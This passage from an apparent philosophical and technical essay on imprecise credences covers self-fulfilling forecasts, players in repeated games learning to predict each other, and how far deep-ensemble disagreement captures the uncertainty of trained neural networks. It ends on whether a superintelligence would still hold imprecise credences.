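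Passing such tests also doesn't make a forecast useful. Perdomo shows that a forecast that passes them all can still have the highest possible performative risk. With the original curve, the regulator's forecast of 0.5 is an example. Her average squared error when she publishes x is 4x²(1 − x)², which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.25 when x is 0.5. A forecast of 0.5 is exactly right about the share of banks that suffer runs, but gives no information about which ones will.

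Pomatto and colleagues prove a related result about experts who may be bluffing. Suppose a tester wants a test that honest, informed experts are likely to pass, and allows any opinion that satisfies Savage's axioms. Then someone who knows nothing can choose his opinion at random so that he is almost as likely to pass, whatever happens. The tester can catch him if she allows only opinions that would merge with every compatible opinion in Blackwell and Dubins's sense.

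Randomising doesn't help if the people in the data react differently from the people the forecast is for. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers an app whose existing and potential users both respond to its predictions. In the worst case, the existing users make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite. The developers' data then confirm a model that is wrong about nearly everyone else. Rodemann and colleagues find a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it, although retraining on the distorted data can improve the guarantees about new people.

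### Opponents who predict each other

Drivers react to a published number, but a player in a game may react to what they think their opponent believes. Kim and Liam each show one side of a coin. Kim wins if the sides match, and Liam wins if they differ. Kim's best move is heads if her credence that Liam will show heads is above 0.5, and tails if it is below 0.5. If Liam can predict her, he will show heads exactly when her credence is below 0.5. Like the forecaster on the bridge, Kim is trying to predict something that depends on her own prediction.

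Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that players can learn to predict each other by playing a game repeatedly, provided their priors contain a grain of truth. Each player has a prior over the other's strategies, chooses the best response to it, and updates by Bayes' rule. The grain of truth condition is demanding, because the prior must give positive probability to the strategy the other player is actually using. It is one way to ensure absolute continuity. When it holds, the players' forecasts of each other become accurate, and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing strategy alone.

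For example, in each round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each considers only strategies that cooperate until some chosen round or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. Whatever prior a player has over these strategies, her best response is also one of them, so both priors contain a grain of truth. The players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever, depending on their priors, and the record then confirms what both expected.

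But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that if we add "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, to this set of strategies, the set no longer contains the best response to some priors. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best responses to priors over those strategies.

John Nachbar showed that for many games, including Kim and Liam's, no set can meet four apparently modest demands:

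- Players learn to predict each other's moves.
- The set remains the same under simple changes to its strategies, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every strategy that randomises, the set includes a deterministic one that makes only moves to which the first gives at least some fixed minimum probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the set.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young found another obstacle in 2001 by adding tiny random amounts to the payoffs. Kim is willing to randomise only if heads and tails are exactly equally good for her. With the added amounts they almost never are, so she picks one side. If Liam had learned to predict her, he would exploit her choice, and she would foresee this. So the players either fail to predict each other or fail to act on their predictions.

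### What a reflective oracle adds

Computer programs that predict each other have a similar problem. If one program simulates a second that is simulating the first, neither ever finishes. A program that could predict itself could also do the opposite of what it predicted. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) avoids these problems by letting programs consult an imaginary device called an oracle. They can ask it whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even if that program also consults the oracle. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random.

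A program might ask the oracle whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, and then do the opposite. The oracle can be consistent only if it says yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and at that probability the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. A forecaster on the bridge could do the same if drivers also responded randomly to a forecast of exactly 0.5.

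Leike and colleagues consider every strategy that a program with access to one such oracle could follow. This set contains all computable strategies and the best responses to suitable priors over the set, so it solves the grain of truth problem. No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but they prove that a program can produce guesses that converge on the answers of at least one such oracle. However, nobody can tell when a guess has become close. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues find that the 2016 paper didn't fully state or prove a solution for Kalai and Lehrer's own setting, and they supply one. If Kim and Liam care about almost nothing but the current round, they learn to show each side about half the time.

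The solution gives up Nachbar's third demand, since its set contains some randomising strategies without deterministic counterparts in the set. Foster and Young's argument fails because the players' payoffs come from programs, which rules out arbitrary random changes to them. The oracle has enough freedom in how it treats programs that never finish to make heads and tails exactly equally good for Kim. So her credence of 0.5 in Liam's next move is precise and correct, but the exact balance that makes her willing to randomise comes partly from the oracle, not only from what she has seen Liam do.

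The solution also requires the players to know what game they are playing. In an example by Leike and colleagues, neither player knows this, and each is almost certain that departing from a particular routine would mean getting nothing ever again. Kim keeps showing heads, heads, tails, and Liam always shows heads. He wins only a third of the rounds when he could win all of them, but he never risks leaving his routine. Thompson sampling solves this problem. A player picks one hypothesis at random according to her current credences, acts on it for a while, and then picks again. If everyone does this, the probability that each player's strategy is nearly the best response approaches 1, even in an unknown game. Even so, the players don't generally learn what would have happened after moves that nobody makes. Similarly, the regulator who settles on a forecast of 0 stops collecting evidence about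 how depositors would react to 0.6.

The hardest assumption to defend is that everyone consults the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues say it is hard to see what could justify this for people, though they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. The assumption matters because there are many reflective oracles. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Its probability of outputting 1 can consistently be 0, 0.5 or 1, the same three values as in the bank example, and choosing an oracle means choosing one of them. If Kim's oracle gave 0 and Liam's gave 1, they would make opposite predictions about the same program. Sharing an oracle therefore means that the players have agreed on a solution before any evidence arrives.

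### Choose, randomise or keep a set?

The regulator's best response is to choose a forecast. If she publishes 0, no bank suffers a run and her forecast is correct. Small mistakes about the curve do little harm, because near 0 refitting brings the forecast back to a self-consistent value. But the evidence supports 0 and 1 equally, so her reason for preferring 0 is that bank runs are bad.

No forecast for the bridge is self-consistent, though randomising between 0.49 and 0.51 gives forecasts that are right on average. But the forecaster knows which number she has drawn, so once she has published 0.49, her credence in a jam is 1. The published number was only a way of influencing drivers without being wrong on average.

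She could instead publish a range, such as 0 to 1. That range must include the true chance, but it gives drivers no guidance, and they will still react to it somehow. If she knows how they will react, she again has a precise credence about the jam. If she doesn't, her credence may be imprecise, but that imprecision comes from ordinary ignorance about drivers, which she could reduce by watching them.

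In both cases the forecaster has a precise credence given each possible announcement, but she hasn't decided which announcement to make. If the regulator represents her beliefs about a run by a set containing 0, 0.5 and 1, the set has several members because that choice is still open. She can shrink it by deciding what to announce, but never by gathering more data.

Evidence may not settle which credence to have when the credence itself affects the outcome. Suppose a diver lands a difficult dive with chance f(x), where x is her own confidence that she will. Suppose also that f(x) = x when x is 0, 0.5 or 1, so each of those credences would be correct if she had it. If she can control her confidence, she still has to choose among them, and she should clearly choose 1.

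Suppose a student studies, and therefore passes, exactly when she gives herself less than an even chance. No precise credence is correct once she adopts it. Suppose also that when her credence ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, she studies irregularly and passes half the time. Her range then contains her true chance, and she may know that this chance is 0.5. But if she made her credence exactly 0.5, she would stop studying and fail. So an imprecise credence can be the correct final state even when she lacks no evidence. A critic could reply that someone who knows her chance is 0.5 already has that credence, whatever she calls it. That depends on how she would bet. If she would bet on passing at any price below 0.5 and against it at any price above, the critic is right. If she would refuse both sides of a bet at every price between 0.4 and 0.6, her credence really is imprecise, and more evidence gives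 her no reason to change it.

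## Does uncertainty in trained neural networks shrink with data and size?

The agents discussed so far have explicit sets of priors and condition each prior on their evidence. Neural networks do neither, but they learn from far more evidence than Ann or Eve had, and researchers can measure how the networks' uncertainty changes as the evidence grows.

A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable settings, called parameters. Given an input, such as a photograph or the beginning of a sentence, it gives each possible answer a single probability, as an agent with precise credences would. Training adjusts the parameters until the network gives high probabilities to the right answers in a large collection of examples. To find out how much a trained network's probabilities depend on chance, researchers compare several networks.

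### Measuring disagreement among copies

Training starts from random parameter values and usually goes through the examples in a random order. Two runs that differ only in these random choices end with different parameters and give somewhat different probabilities. A group of networks trained this way is called a deep ensemble. Researchers treat the differences among its members as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data or a better model could reduce.

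Some methods need less computation because they get several versions out of one network. Monte Carlo dropout switches off a random set of the network's internal units for each prediction. The Laplace approximation centers a bell curve on the trained parameter values and draws new values from it. Both are meant to approximate the posterior that Bayes' rule would give over the parameters, which nobody can calculate exactly for a large network.

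The usual measure of disagreement is based on entropy:

epistemic uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

Suppose two copies of a network classify a photograph as a cat or a dog. If one copy gives "cat" a probability of 1 and the other gives "dog" a probability of 1, their average prediction gives each animal 0.5 and has an entropy of one bit. Each copy's prediction has an entropy of 0, so the epistemic uncertainty, which is the difference, is one bit. If both copies instead give each animal 0.5, the average prediction and each copy's prediction all have an entropy of one bit, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0.

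The formula counts the whole bit in the second case as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance and which learning could not remove. That may be wrong, because the photograph might show a breed of dog that a vet would recognise at once but neither copy has learned.

### Why an ensemble is not a credal set

A deep ensemble contains the functions that one training recipe happens to produce, not those that an agent's evidence or judgement leaves open. Its members share an architecture, training data and a training method, so they also share any errors these cause.

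Suppose two copies of a network give rain tomorrow probabilities of 0.75 and 0.85. If the true chance is p and the forecast is q, a standard measure of the forecast's error is the extra loss it leads to on average:

p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

One way to pool the two forecasts is to take the geometric mean of their probabilities for each outcome and rescale the results to add up to 1, which gives rain a probability of 0.805. The table shows the errors for two possible true chances of rain.

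| True chance of rain | Average error of the copies | Error of the pooled forecast | Share of the error removed by pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.0080 | 0.0001 | 99% |
| 0.6 | 0.1187 | 0.1108 | 7% |

Pooling lowers the error by 0.0079 in both rows because the reduction depends only on how much the copies differ. If the true chance is 0.8, their disagreement accounts for almost all of their error. If it is 0.6, both copies are too confident of rain, and their disagreement gives little indication of this. Both copies would also favour paying 0.70 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, so the pair is effectively sharp for that bet. If the true chance is 0.6, buying at that price loses 0.10 a ticket on average.

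Ann and Bob likewise came to agree on a 0.7 chance of heads when the true chance was 0.9, which both had ruled out. A network's architecture can exclude the truth as firmly as a prior does, and an approximate posterior over its parameters can then narrow around the best function the architecture allows.

### Disagreement falls slowly with size

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much of a language model's error its copies' disagreement reveals. A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and its loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually came next. They divide the loss into three parts:

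average loss of one copy = irreducible loss + invisible error + visible error

The irreducible loss is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because people's writing isn't fully predictable. The visible error is the amount by which pooling the copies lowers the loss, and the invisible error is the error that remains after pooling. In the second row of the rain example, the visible error is 0.0079 and the invisible error is 0.1108.

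Treating everything above the irreducible loss as epistemic uncertainty requires the models to be calibrated, meaning that words they give a 70 per cent chance come next 70 per cent of the time. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues checked this by fitting corrections that used only the models' own predictions. These corrections lowered the loss by less than 1 per cent of the estimated reducible loss for the small models the team trained, and by less than 0.34 per cent of the total loss for 45 public models. A model can be calibrated without having learned much, since a program that ignored the context and always gave each word its overall frequency in the language would be perfectly calibrated.

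They made 72 comparisons among public models with 7 million to 671 billion parameters. Some comparisons were between models that differed only in their random choices, and others were between models with different training recipes or from two generations of a developer's models. All the models predicted web text from August 2026, which reduced the chance that they had trained on it. The researchers also trained their own family of models, with up to 170 million parameters, that read text one character at a time.

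In every family, disagreement fell as a power of the number of parameters N:

disagreement ∝ N^(−γ), with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20

These exponents are small. At γ = 0.12, a model ten times larger still has 76 per cent of the disagreement (10^(−0.12)), and a model a hundred times larger has 58 per cent. Halving the disagreement would take about 320 times as many parameters.

The invisible error fell faster than disagreement, with exponents of about 0.17 to 0.33. In the comparisons between two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the exponents were 0.118 for disagreement and 0.276 for invisible error. At those rates, a tenfold increase in size would leave 76 per cent of the disagreement but 53 per cent of the invisible error.

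Disagreement shrank most slowly on words that are hard to predict, which make up a growing share of the total as models improve. It was also higher, sometimes several times higher, on specialised material such as folk tunes in musical notation, records of chess games and formal proofs. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues think the hard words help explain why disagreement falls so slowly, but they don't know what produces the power law.

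### Most of the remaining error is shared

The comparison between visible and invisible error depends on the irreducible loss, which nobody knows for human writing. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated that it lies between 0.260 and 0.334 nats per byte (a byte is roughly one character). The upper end is the lowest loss that any model had achieved on the text. The table applies both ends of the range to their measurements of Delphi, an open family of language models with three copies at each size.

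| Parameters | Average loss | Disagreement | Visible share, lowest irreducible loss | Visible share, highest irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 447 million | 0.665 | 0.0309 | 7.6% | 9.3% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.551 | 0.0229 | 7.9% | 10.6% |
| 3.4 billion | 0.492 | 0.0190 | 8.2% | 12.0% |
| 9.7 billion | 0.446 | 0.0162 | 8.7% | 14.4% |

Disagreement between copies reveals about a seventh of what the largest Delphi model still has to learn, even on the assumption that makes disagreement look most informative. For the other families whose copies differ only in random choices, the share is about 5 to 15 per cent. The share rises with model size, but only slightly on the lowest estimate of the irreducible loss. The larger Delphi models also trained on far more text, so their figures mix the effects of size and data.

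Ravanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that ensembles capture a growing share of epistemic uncertainty as models grow. Their fits show this trend, but it is slow. If both power laws they fitted to Delphi continued to hold, disagreement would not account for half of the remaining error until models were about five million times larger than the largest in the table. We also can't tell from their data whether the invisible error or the total reducible error follows a power law. If the total does, the formula eventually makes disagreement larger than the whole error, which is impossible, so at least one of the laws would have to break down.

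A developer could use the same resources for one larger model instead of several copies. Pooling the copies removes only the visible error, while a larger model also reduces the errors they share. The larger model had the lower loss in most comparisons, though the gap generally narrowed with size and ensembles sometimes did better on specialised text.

A new generation of training data and methods seems to have added little disagreement between models, though it might have been expected to make them share fewer errors. At a billion parameters, the fitted disagreement was about 0.029 nats per byte for pairs of Qwen models from different generations, against 0.021 to 0.027 for families whose copies differ only in their random choices. The comparison is rough because the families also differ in quality and in how they divide up text, and both Qwen generations come from one developer.

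### More data and shared training

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues could measure the effect of training data only in their character-level models. Training adjusts a public model's parameters in smaller steps over time, on a schedule timed to the end of the run, so a version saved halfway isn't comparable with one that completed its training on half the data. For their own models, they ran a separate final phase of training at each amount of data. Disagreement changed little between about 25 bytes of training text per parameter and 400, the most they tried.

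Ten times as much text per parameter left the copies almost as far apart as before, whereas a thousand tosses of the coin cut the width of the three-prior set from 0.8 to 0.008. A likely reason is that a network of fixed size can't represent everything in the text, so each copy settles on a slightly different compromise, and more text doesn't make any one of them the right one.

When a language model makes a prediction, the preceding text is also evidence. The copies' disagreement dropped substantially over the first few words of context. Beyond about 16 tokens (words or fragments of words), the disagreement depended only weakly on context length, even when the researchers gave pairs of Qwen models more than 32,000 tokens.

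How much the copies disagree also depends on how they came about. In one experiment, the researchers trained a single model for part of its run and then continued from that point several times, with the remaining text in a different order each time. Every copy still saw the same total amount of text. Compared with fully separate copies, the share of disagreement lost was approximately

0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

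where b/T is the fraction of training that the copies had in common. Copies that share the first 1 per cent of training lose about 11 per cent of the disagreement, and those that share the first half lose about 63 per cent. The formula gives 82 per cent for copies that share the first nine tenths, though this goes beyond the fractions the researchers tried.

Many methods that need little compute create even less variety, because they vary only a small set of parameters added to a finished model. Copies made this way disagreed between two and four times less than copies that had branched at the same point and continued training in full. Someone using such a method could easily mistake the low disagreement it produces for a sign that the model is confident.

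The opposite adjustment, rewarding copies for differing from one another, didn't help either. It increased disagreement at every model size but also made each copy worse, which largely cancelled the gain from pooling them.

### Image classifiers and the 1/N benchmark

In statistical theory, the benchmark is that an identifiable model's epistemic uncertainty falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is now the number of training examples. A model is identifiable if different parameter values always give different predictions. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) derives this rate for linear regression, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of inputs. With P weights, the average epistemic uncertainty is about P/(2N) nats for large N. For a model with ten weights, that is about 0.005 nats after 1,000 examples and 0.0005 after 10,000.

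Neural networks aren't identifiable, because swapping two internal units together with their connections changes the parameters but not the predictions. A network can also have far more parameters than training examples. ResNet-18, one of the image classifiers in the study, has 11.7 million parameters but was trained on a standard set of only 50,000 small photographs.

Rosso and colleagues trained classifiers of several designs on growing portions of such collections and estimated their uncertainty with deep ensembles, dropout and several approximations to the posterior. In most cases epistemic uncertainty fell as a power of the number of examples, but the exponent changed with the network's design, the dropout rate and the training method in ways the researchers couldn't predict. The 1/N rate reappeared when they replaced a small network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters.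 For another small network that classified points on a plane, extrapolating the trend from the first few thousand examples gave the correct uncertainty after a million.

In one case uncertainty rose with data. The researchers combined dropout with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for parameter values whose neighbours do about equally well. They suggest that with more data this method finds broader regions of parameter values, which contain a greater variety of functions. If so, uncertainty would have risen because the added data changed which functions the samples came from, whereas in dilation a fixed set of priors responds to new evidence.

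The results for size were also mixed. In Vision Transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, uncertainty fell as a power of size, with exponents below 0.2. In ResNets, it rose with size under one estimation method and stayed roughly flat under dropout. Because the trend depends on the estimation method, measured uncertainty is a poor guide to how much a network has learned.

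The researchers also trained Phi-2, a finished language model from Microsoft, on growing portions of two collections of questions. Its uncertainty did not change. They think the vast amount of text in the original training had already saturated the estimates, so the comparatively tiny amount of extra data made no difference. But their method varied only add-on parameters around one finished model, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that this leaves out much of the disagreement. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much Phi-2 still had to learn.

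Rosso and colleagues take their results to show that large amounts of data are typically not enough to make epistemic uncertainty negligible. This fits the persistent disagreement among the character-level models. But Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that such measurements capture only the visible part of the uncertainty, and the rest could be many times larger.

### Error against a known truth

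One way to measure the whole error is to train networks on synthetic data whose true probabilities are known. Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, created such data using about 15,000 photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. For each of the three classes, they trained a normalizing flow, an image generator that can also calculate exactly how probable it was to produce any given image. Bayes' rule then gives the exact probability that an image came from the cat generator. The irreducible loss on these data is known to be 0.012 nats.

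The table shows how much reducible error two kinds of classifier had left after training on different numbers of generated images. It gives the error in nats and as a multiple of the irreducible loss.

| Training images | ResNet-18, error | ResNet-18, multiple | Vision Transformer, error | Vision Transformer, multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.160 | 13.3 | 0.131 | 10.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.090 | 7.5 | 0.141 | 11.8 |
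| 5,000 | 0.058 | 4.8 | 0.099 | 8.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.033 | 2.8 | 0.117 | 9.8 |
| 40,000 | 0.026 | 2.2 | 0.117 | 9.8 |

The ResNet's error fell to about a sixth of its starting value. The Vision Transformer, trained from scratch, did slightly better at first and then stalled with an error about ten times the irreducible loss. Both could have learned the exact probabilities from their training data. For five larger or different networks, Khorasani and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.030 to 0.135 to the fall in error from 100 to 10,000 images. With an exponent of 0.030, training on a hundred times as many images reduces the error by 13 per cent.

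They emphasise that reducible error keeps falling when the total loss seems to have levelled off, and explain that irreducible loss makes up most of the total when there are many images. But in the table the reducible error is always at least twice the irreducible loss, so that explanation doesn't fit these two networks. It is more plausible for their harder collection of images, which has up to a thousand categories and an irreducible loss of about 0.10 nats. The exponents for that collection were smaller still, between 0.003 and 0.027 for four of the designs, and the error of the fifth rose for a while before it fell.

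The probabilities are exact only for the generated images, and real photographs may differ from these in ways that matter. The study also measured how far networks were from the truth, not how much copies of a network disagreed. But it shows that a network can stop improving while it still has much to learn. If several copies stalled in the same way, their agreement would hide how much they had left to learn.

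### When the disagreement collapses

Epistemic collapse is the term for measured epistemic uncertainty becoming very small although the networks still lack information. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, using image classifiers with 4 to 41 million parameters. Larger networks were more accurate and better at detecting images from categories missing from their training. Yet the epistemic share of total uncertainty, measured with the entropy formula, fell to about 20 per cent in the largest.

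Part of the fall follows from the formula's arithmetic. Suppose the copies' average prediction gives "dog" a probability of 0.005 and "cat" 0.995. Two copies disagree most when one gives "dog" 0 and the other gives it 0.01, and epistemic uncertainty is then only 11 per cent of the total. With ten copies, nine could give 0 and one 0.05, which raises the share to 37 per cent. With a hundred, 99 could give 0 and one 0.5, which raises it to 78 per cent. So when a small ensemble is very confident, the formula classifies most of its remaining uncertainty as aleatoric, whatever the cause. Christensen and colleagues proved where this limit lies for two possible answers, and conjecture that a similar limit holds for more.

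In the experiments, the supposedly aleatoric part was often better than the epistemic part at identifying images from unfamiliar categories. This shouldn't happen if the formula separates ignorance from chance. The two kinds of uncertainty are therefore hard to tell apart where networks are most confident. Adding copies raised the epistemic share, as expected from the arithmetic.

They don't think arithmetic is the only cause. They cite a proposal by Andreas Kirsch that a large network may behave like an ensemble internally, averaging over its many parts so that separate copies are more alike. They also cite Fellaji and Pennerath, who found that epistemic uncertainty can become small in large networks even with limited training data. Neither the formula's limit nor internal averaging requires the network to have learned the right answer.

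Collapse can be severe in graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules and road maps by repeatedly combining information from neighbouring points. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) tested ensembles of five models on estimating traffic speeds across a road network from measurements at some of its points. The paper compared them with a trivial method that gave every location the same bell curve, fitted to the known speeds. On a typical measurement, the trivial method assigned the true speed nearly three times as much probability density as the ensemble did. The ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere, and sometimes highest at points where the speed was known.

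On six other datasets, the ensembles beat the trivial method but hardly improved on one network. On tasks with a fixed list of answers, they gave the right answer under 1 per cent more probability than a single network, compared with about 20 per cent more in well-known studies of images. On numerical predictions, the gain was typically about 5 per cent. Ensembles of ten did no better. Vieira and colleagues link the problem to how these networks smooth out differences between neighbouring points, which also limits how far separately trained copies can diverge. On the road network, a Bayesian version of a similar network did slightly better than the trivial method, so the data did not require the copies to be so confident.

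### Knowledge or shared mistakes?

Copies of a network might agree because they have learned the truth or because they make the same mistakes. Results from language models give some support to the first explanation. The estimated reducible error falls by 54 to 66 per cent from the smallest Delphi model to the largest, depending on the irreducible loss, so the larger models have learned a great deal that the smaller ones hadn't. Copies also disagree most on hard words and unfamiliar material, where one would expect ignorance.

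Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report that among the larger public models, disagreement was better than a single model's entropy at predicting which pieces of text had the most reducible error. They didn't have the true probabilities, so they used a larger model, often from the same family, as a stand-in. Mistakes that the whole family shares wouldn't count as errors on this test.

Shared mistakes still account for most of the reducible error in these models, at least 85 per cent judging by copies that differ only in random choices. The branching experiment shows that agreement can rise without additional evidence, since copies that shared half their training disagreed far less after reading just as much text. The stalled Vision Transformer and the overconfident traffic forecasts show that a model can have low uncertainty or a levelled-off error and still have much left to learn.

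The copies' average error is at least as large as their disagreement, whatever the truth is. The rest of that error is the pooled forecast's own error, which can't be negative. Copies that agree might have almost no error or a very large one. An agent who used an ensemble as her credal set could therefore trust its range when it was wide, but when it was narrow she would need some other reason to think it contained the truth.

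A record of past predictions can also help show whether to trust copies of a network when they agree. Such records can be kept for text, photographs and traffic speeds, because the next word appears, someone labels the animal, and a sensor records the speed. A forecaster who kept one could notice that when two copies both said 0.8, they were right only six times in ten. But calibration on ordinary text gives little assurance about a question whose answer never appears in the data, such as where in an identified set the true value lies. Copies with the same training may well give similar answers to such a question, and more examples of the same kind would not reveal whether those answers are right.

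## Would a superintelligence with vast data still hold imprecise credences?

A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person at almost every intellectual task, would have more data than the networks researchers have tested so far and could think about it for much longer. On one view, this would make all its credences precise, because imprecision is only a sign of unfinished thinking. On a rival view, the evidence on some questions does not support any precise credence, and even a perfect reasoner would suspend judgement about them.

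### Imprecision as unfinished thought

Suppose someone asks Mona whether the 10^30th decimal digit of pi is a 7. Nobody has calculated that far, but the definition of pi determines the answer, so she has all the evidence she needs. Her credence is 0.1, because each digit makes up about a tenth of those calculated so far. A long enough calculation would move her credence to 0 or 1.

A credence can also be imprecise because someone hasn't finished working through the evidence. Mona owns 40,000 pages of port records and has an hour to say whether more grain left the port in 1910 than in 1909. She reads thirty pages and can't tell whether they are typical, so her credence ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. A computer that added up every page would have a credence of 0 or 1 on the same evidence.

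Someone who thinks imprecision comes from limited thought can say that most imprecise credences are like Mona's. People who can't put a number on the effect of a tax have rarely worked out all the implications of the studies they know. On this view, an exact credence is a standard, like the correct total of a column of figures, and a superintelligence would come much closer to it than people do.

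But this view needs more than fast calculation. Two agents who condition on the same evidence are sure to reach the same credences only if they start from the same prior, so the rules of good reasoning would have to single out one prior. The usual proposal is to favor simpler hypotheses. One exact version writes each hypothesis as a computer program and halves its prior weight for every extra bit of length. But the length depends on the programming language. Suppose K and L are the only hypotheses, and K takes 100 bits and L takes 110 in one language, while K takes 110 and L takes 100 in another. An agent who uses the first language gives K a prior credence of 0.999, and an agent who uses the second gives it 0.001.

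Data often make this difference harmless. If the observations are a million times more probable under K than under L, both agents end up with a credence of at least 0.999 in K. But if K and L give every possible observation the same probability, their credences in K stay at 0.999 and 0.001 forever, although both agents have finished their calculations. A defender of precision could reply that one language is the natural one to use, but she would need a reason for choosing it that did not rest on another judgement about simplicity.

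### DiGiovanni's case for suspending judgement

Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written a series of essays on the subject, thinks that imprecision of this last kind is the correct final state. On his account, when an agent's evidence and principles of reasoning don't determine a precise credence, there isn't one for her to find with more thought, and picking one is arbitrary.

He applies this to impartial altruists, who count everyone's welfare equally, wherever and whenever they live. His normative premise, as *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* restates it, is that to justify preferring act A to act B on impartial grounds, we must in some sense expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences of both acts, would give A the higher expected value. His conceptual premise is that if our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have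 no grounds for expecting A's value to be higher than, lower than or equal to B's. His empirical premise is that our understanding is in fact that coarse. He concludes that impartial altruism gives us no reason to prefer any act to any other, though honesty, compassion and other values can still give us one.

Perhaps we should trust our best guess. Suppose Ned is judging a policy that saves 50 lives on one account of how it works and causes 40 deaths on another. His credence in the favourable account ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, so the expected result ranges from 13 lives lost to 23 saved. His intuition favours the policy. If he knew that intuitions like his were twice as likely to favour the right account as the wrong one, conditioning on the intuition would raise the range to between 1.5 and 34 lives saved. The whole range would then favour the policy, so he could choose as if his credence were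 precise.

Ned could know this only from cases in which he later learned who was right. Without such a record, he might allow that his intuition is anywhere from half to twice as likely when the favourable account is true as when it is false. The range then widens to run from 24 lives lost to 34 saved. So DiGiovanni treats an intuition about an act's total consequences as one more piece of evidence to weigh, and denies that it can break a tie between the others.

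Another objection is that agents who can't compare their options lose money. Suppose Ned can't compare prizes A and B. He holds A and a pound, swaps both for B because he sees no reason not to, and then swaps B for A, which leaves him with A but without the pound. DiGiovanni replies that the argument assumes each choice should ignore the earlier ones. Ned can avoid the loss by refusing to swap for anything worse than what he has already given up.

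*A challenge to Premise 1* challenges the argument on its own terms. If the normative premise is about the verdict of a better-informed evaluator, we may be able to reach that verdict indirectly. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide which of prizes A and B goes into the left box, puts the other in the right box, and adds ten pounds to the left. Whatever values a member of Ned's credal set gives to A and B, the left box has an expected value ten pounds higher. So Ned can expect a better-informed evaluator to value the left box more, on average, without knowing anything about the prizes. But this depends on the coin, which guarantees that the unknown difference between A and B is equally likely to favour either box, and a choice between two policies comes with no such guarantee.

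### Hypotheses that nobody has conceived

DiGiovanni's empirical premise rests mainly on unawareness. An agent may picture some outcomes only vaguely, such as "humanity settles other planets", and may not have thought of others at all.

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a milder condition, now called Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but have no grounds for assigning them probabilities. *Knightian uncertainty* defends the idea against the standard view in economics that such uncertainty doesn't exist, and suggests that some of the problems AI raises may be examples. *Dark Speculation* (2025) distinguishes it from what John Kay and Mervyn King call radical uncertainty, in which nobody can even conceive of all the relevant events. Doctors can use laboratory tests to identify liver damage from a drug and record it, and statisticians can then pool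 the cases. *Dark Speculation* argues that the most advanced AI differs because people have not yet imagined many of the harms it might do.

More data can make unawareness worse if an agent accounts for her unawareness in the most direct way. Suppose she has credence 0.99 that a coin is fair and 0.01 in "something I haven't thought of". If the coin is fair, any exact record of n tosses has a probability of 1 in 2^n. The other hypothesis doesn't give the record any particular probability, so she allows every value from 0 to 1.

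| Tosses | Lowest credence that the coin is fair | Highest credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 5 | 0.756 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.088 | 1.000 |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 1.000 |

The results of the tosses don't change these figures, because some hypothesis she hasn't conceived of might have predicted those results exactly, whatever they were. She can learn from the tosses only if she limits how well such a hypothesis could have predicted the data, and the data don't provide that limit.

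Evidence can still reveal that a hypothesis is missing. By the end of the nineteenth century, astronomers knew that Newton's theory left about 43 seconds of arc per century unexplained in the slow turning of Mercury's orbit. More observations only confirmed the discrepancy. Explaining it required a new theory of gravity, which Albert Einstein developed in 1915.

Felin and Holweg (2024) use a similar point against AI. They argue that it is largely backward-looking and imitative, while people can form theories that go beyond existing data and then experiment to produce new data, as they did with heavier-than-air flight. This may be true of a system that only predicts what resembles its training data. But the example doesn't show that a machine can't propose and test theories, and *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports that AI scientists already generate novel hypotheses and discover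 physical laws.

A superintelligence could therefore be much less unaware than people are, but it could not consider everything. There are about 2 × 10^90 programs of 300 bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An ideal reasoner with no limits on calculation could go through all programs, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give each one, which brings back the choice of language. So unawareness supports the view that imprecision comes from limited thought, but the weights would still be arbitrary after the agent had thought of everything.

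### Estimating what a model leaves out

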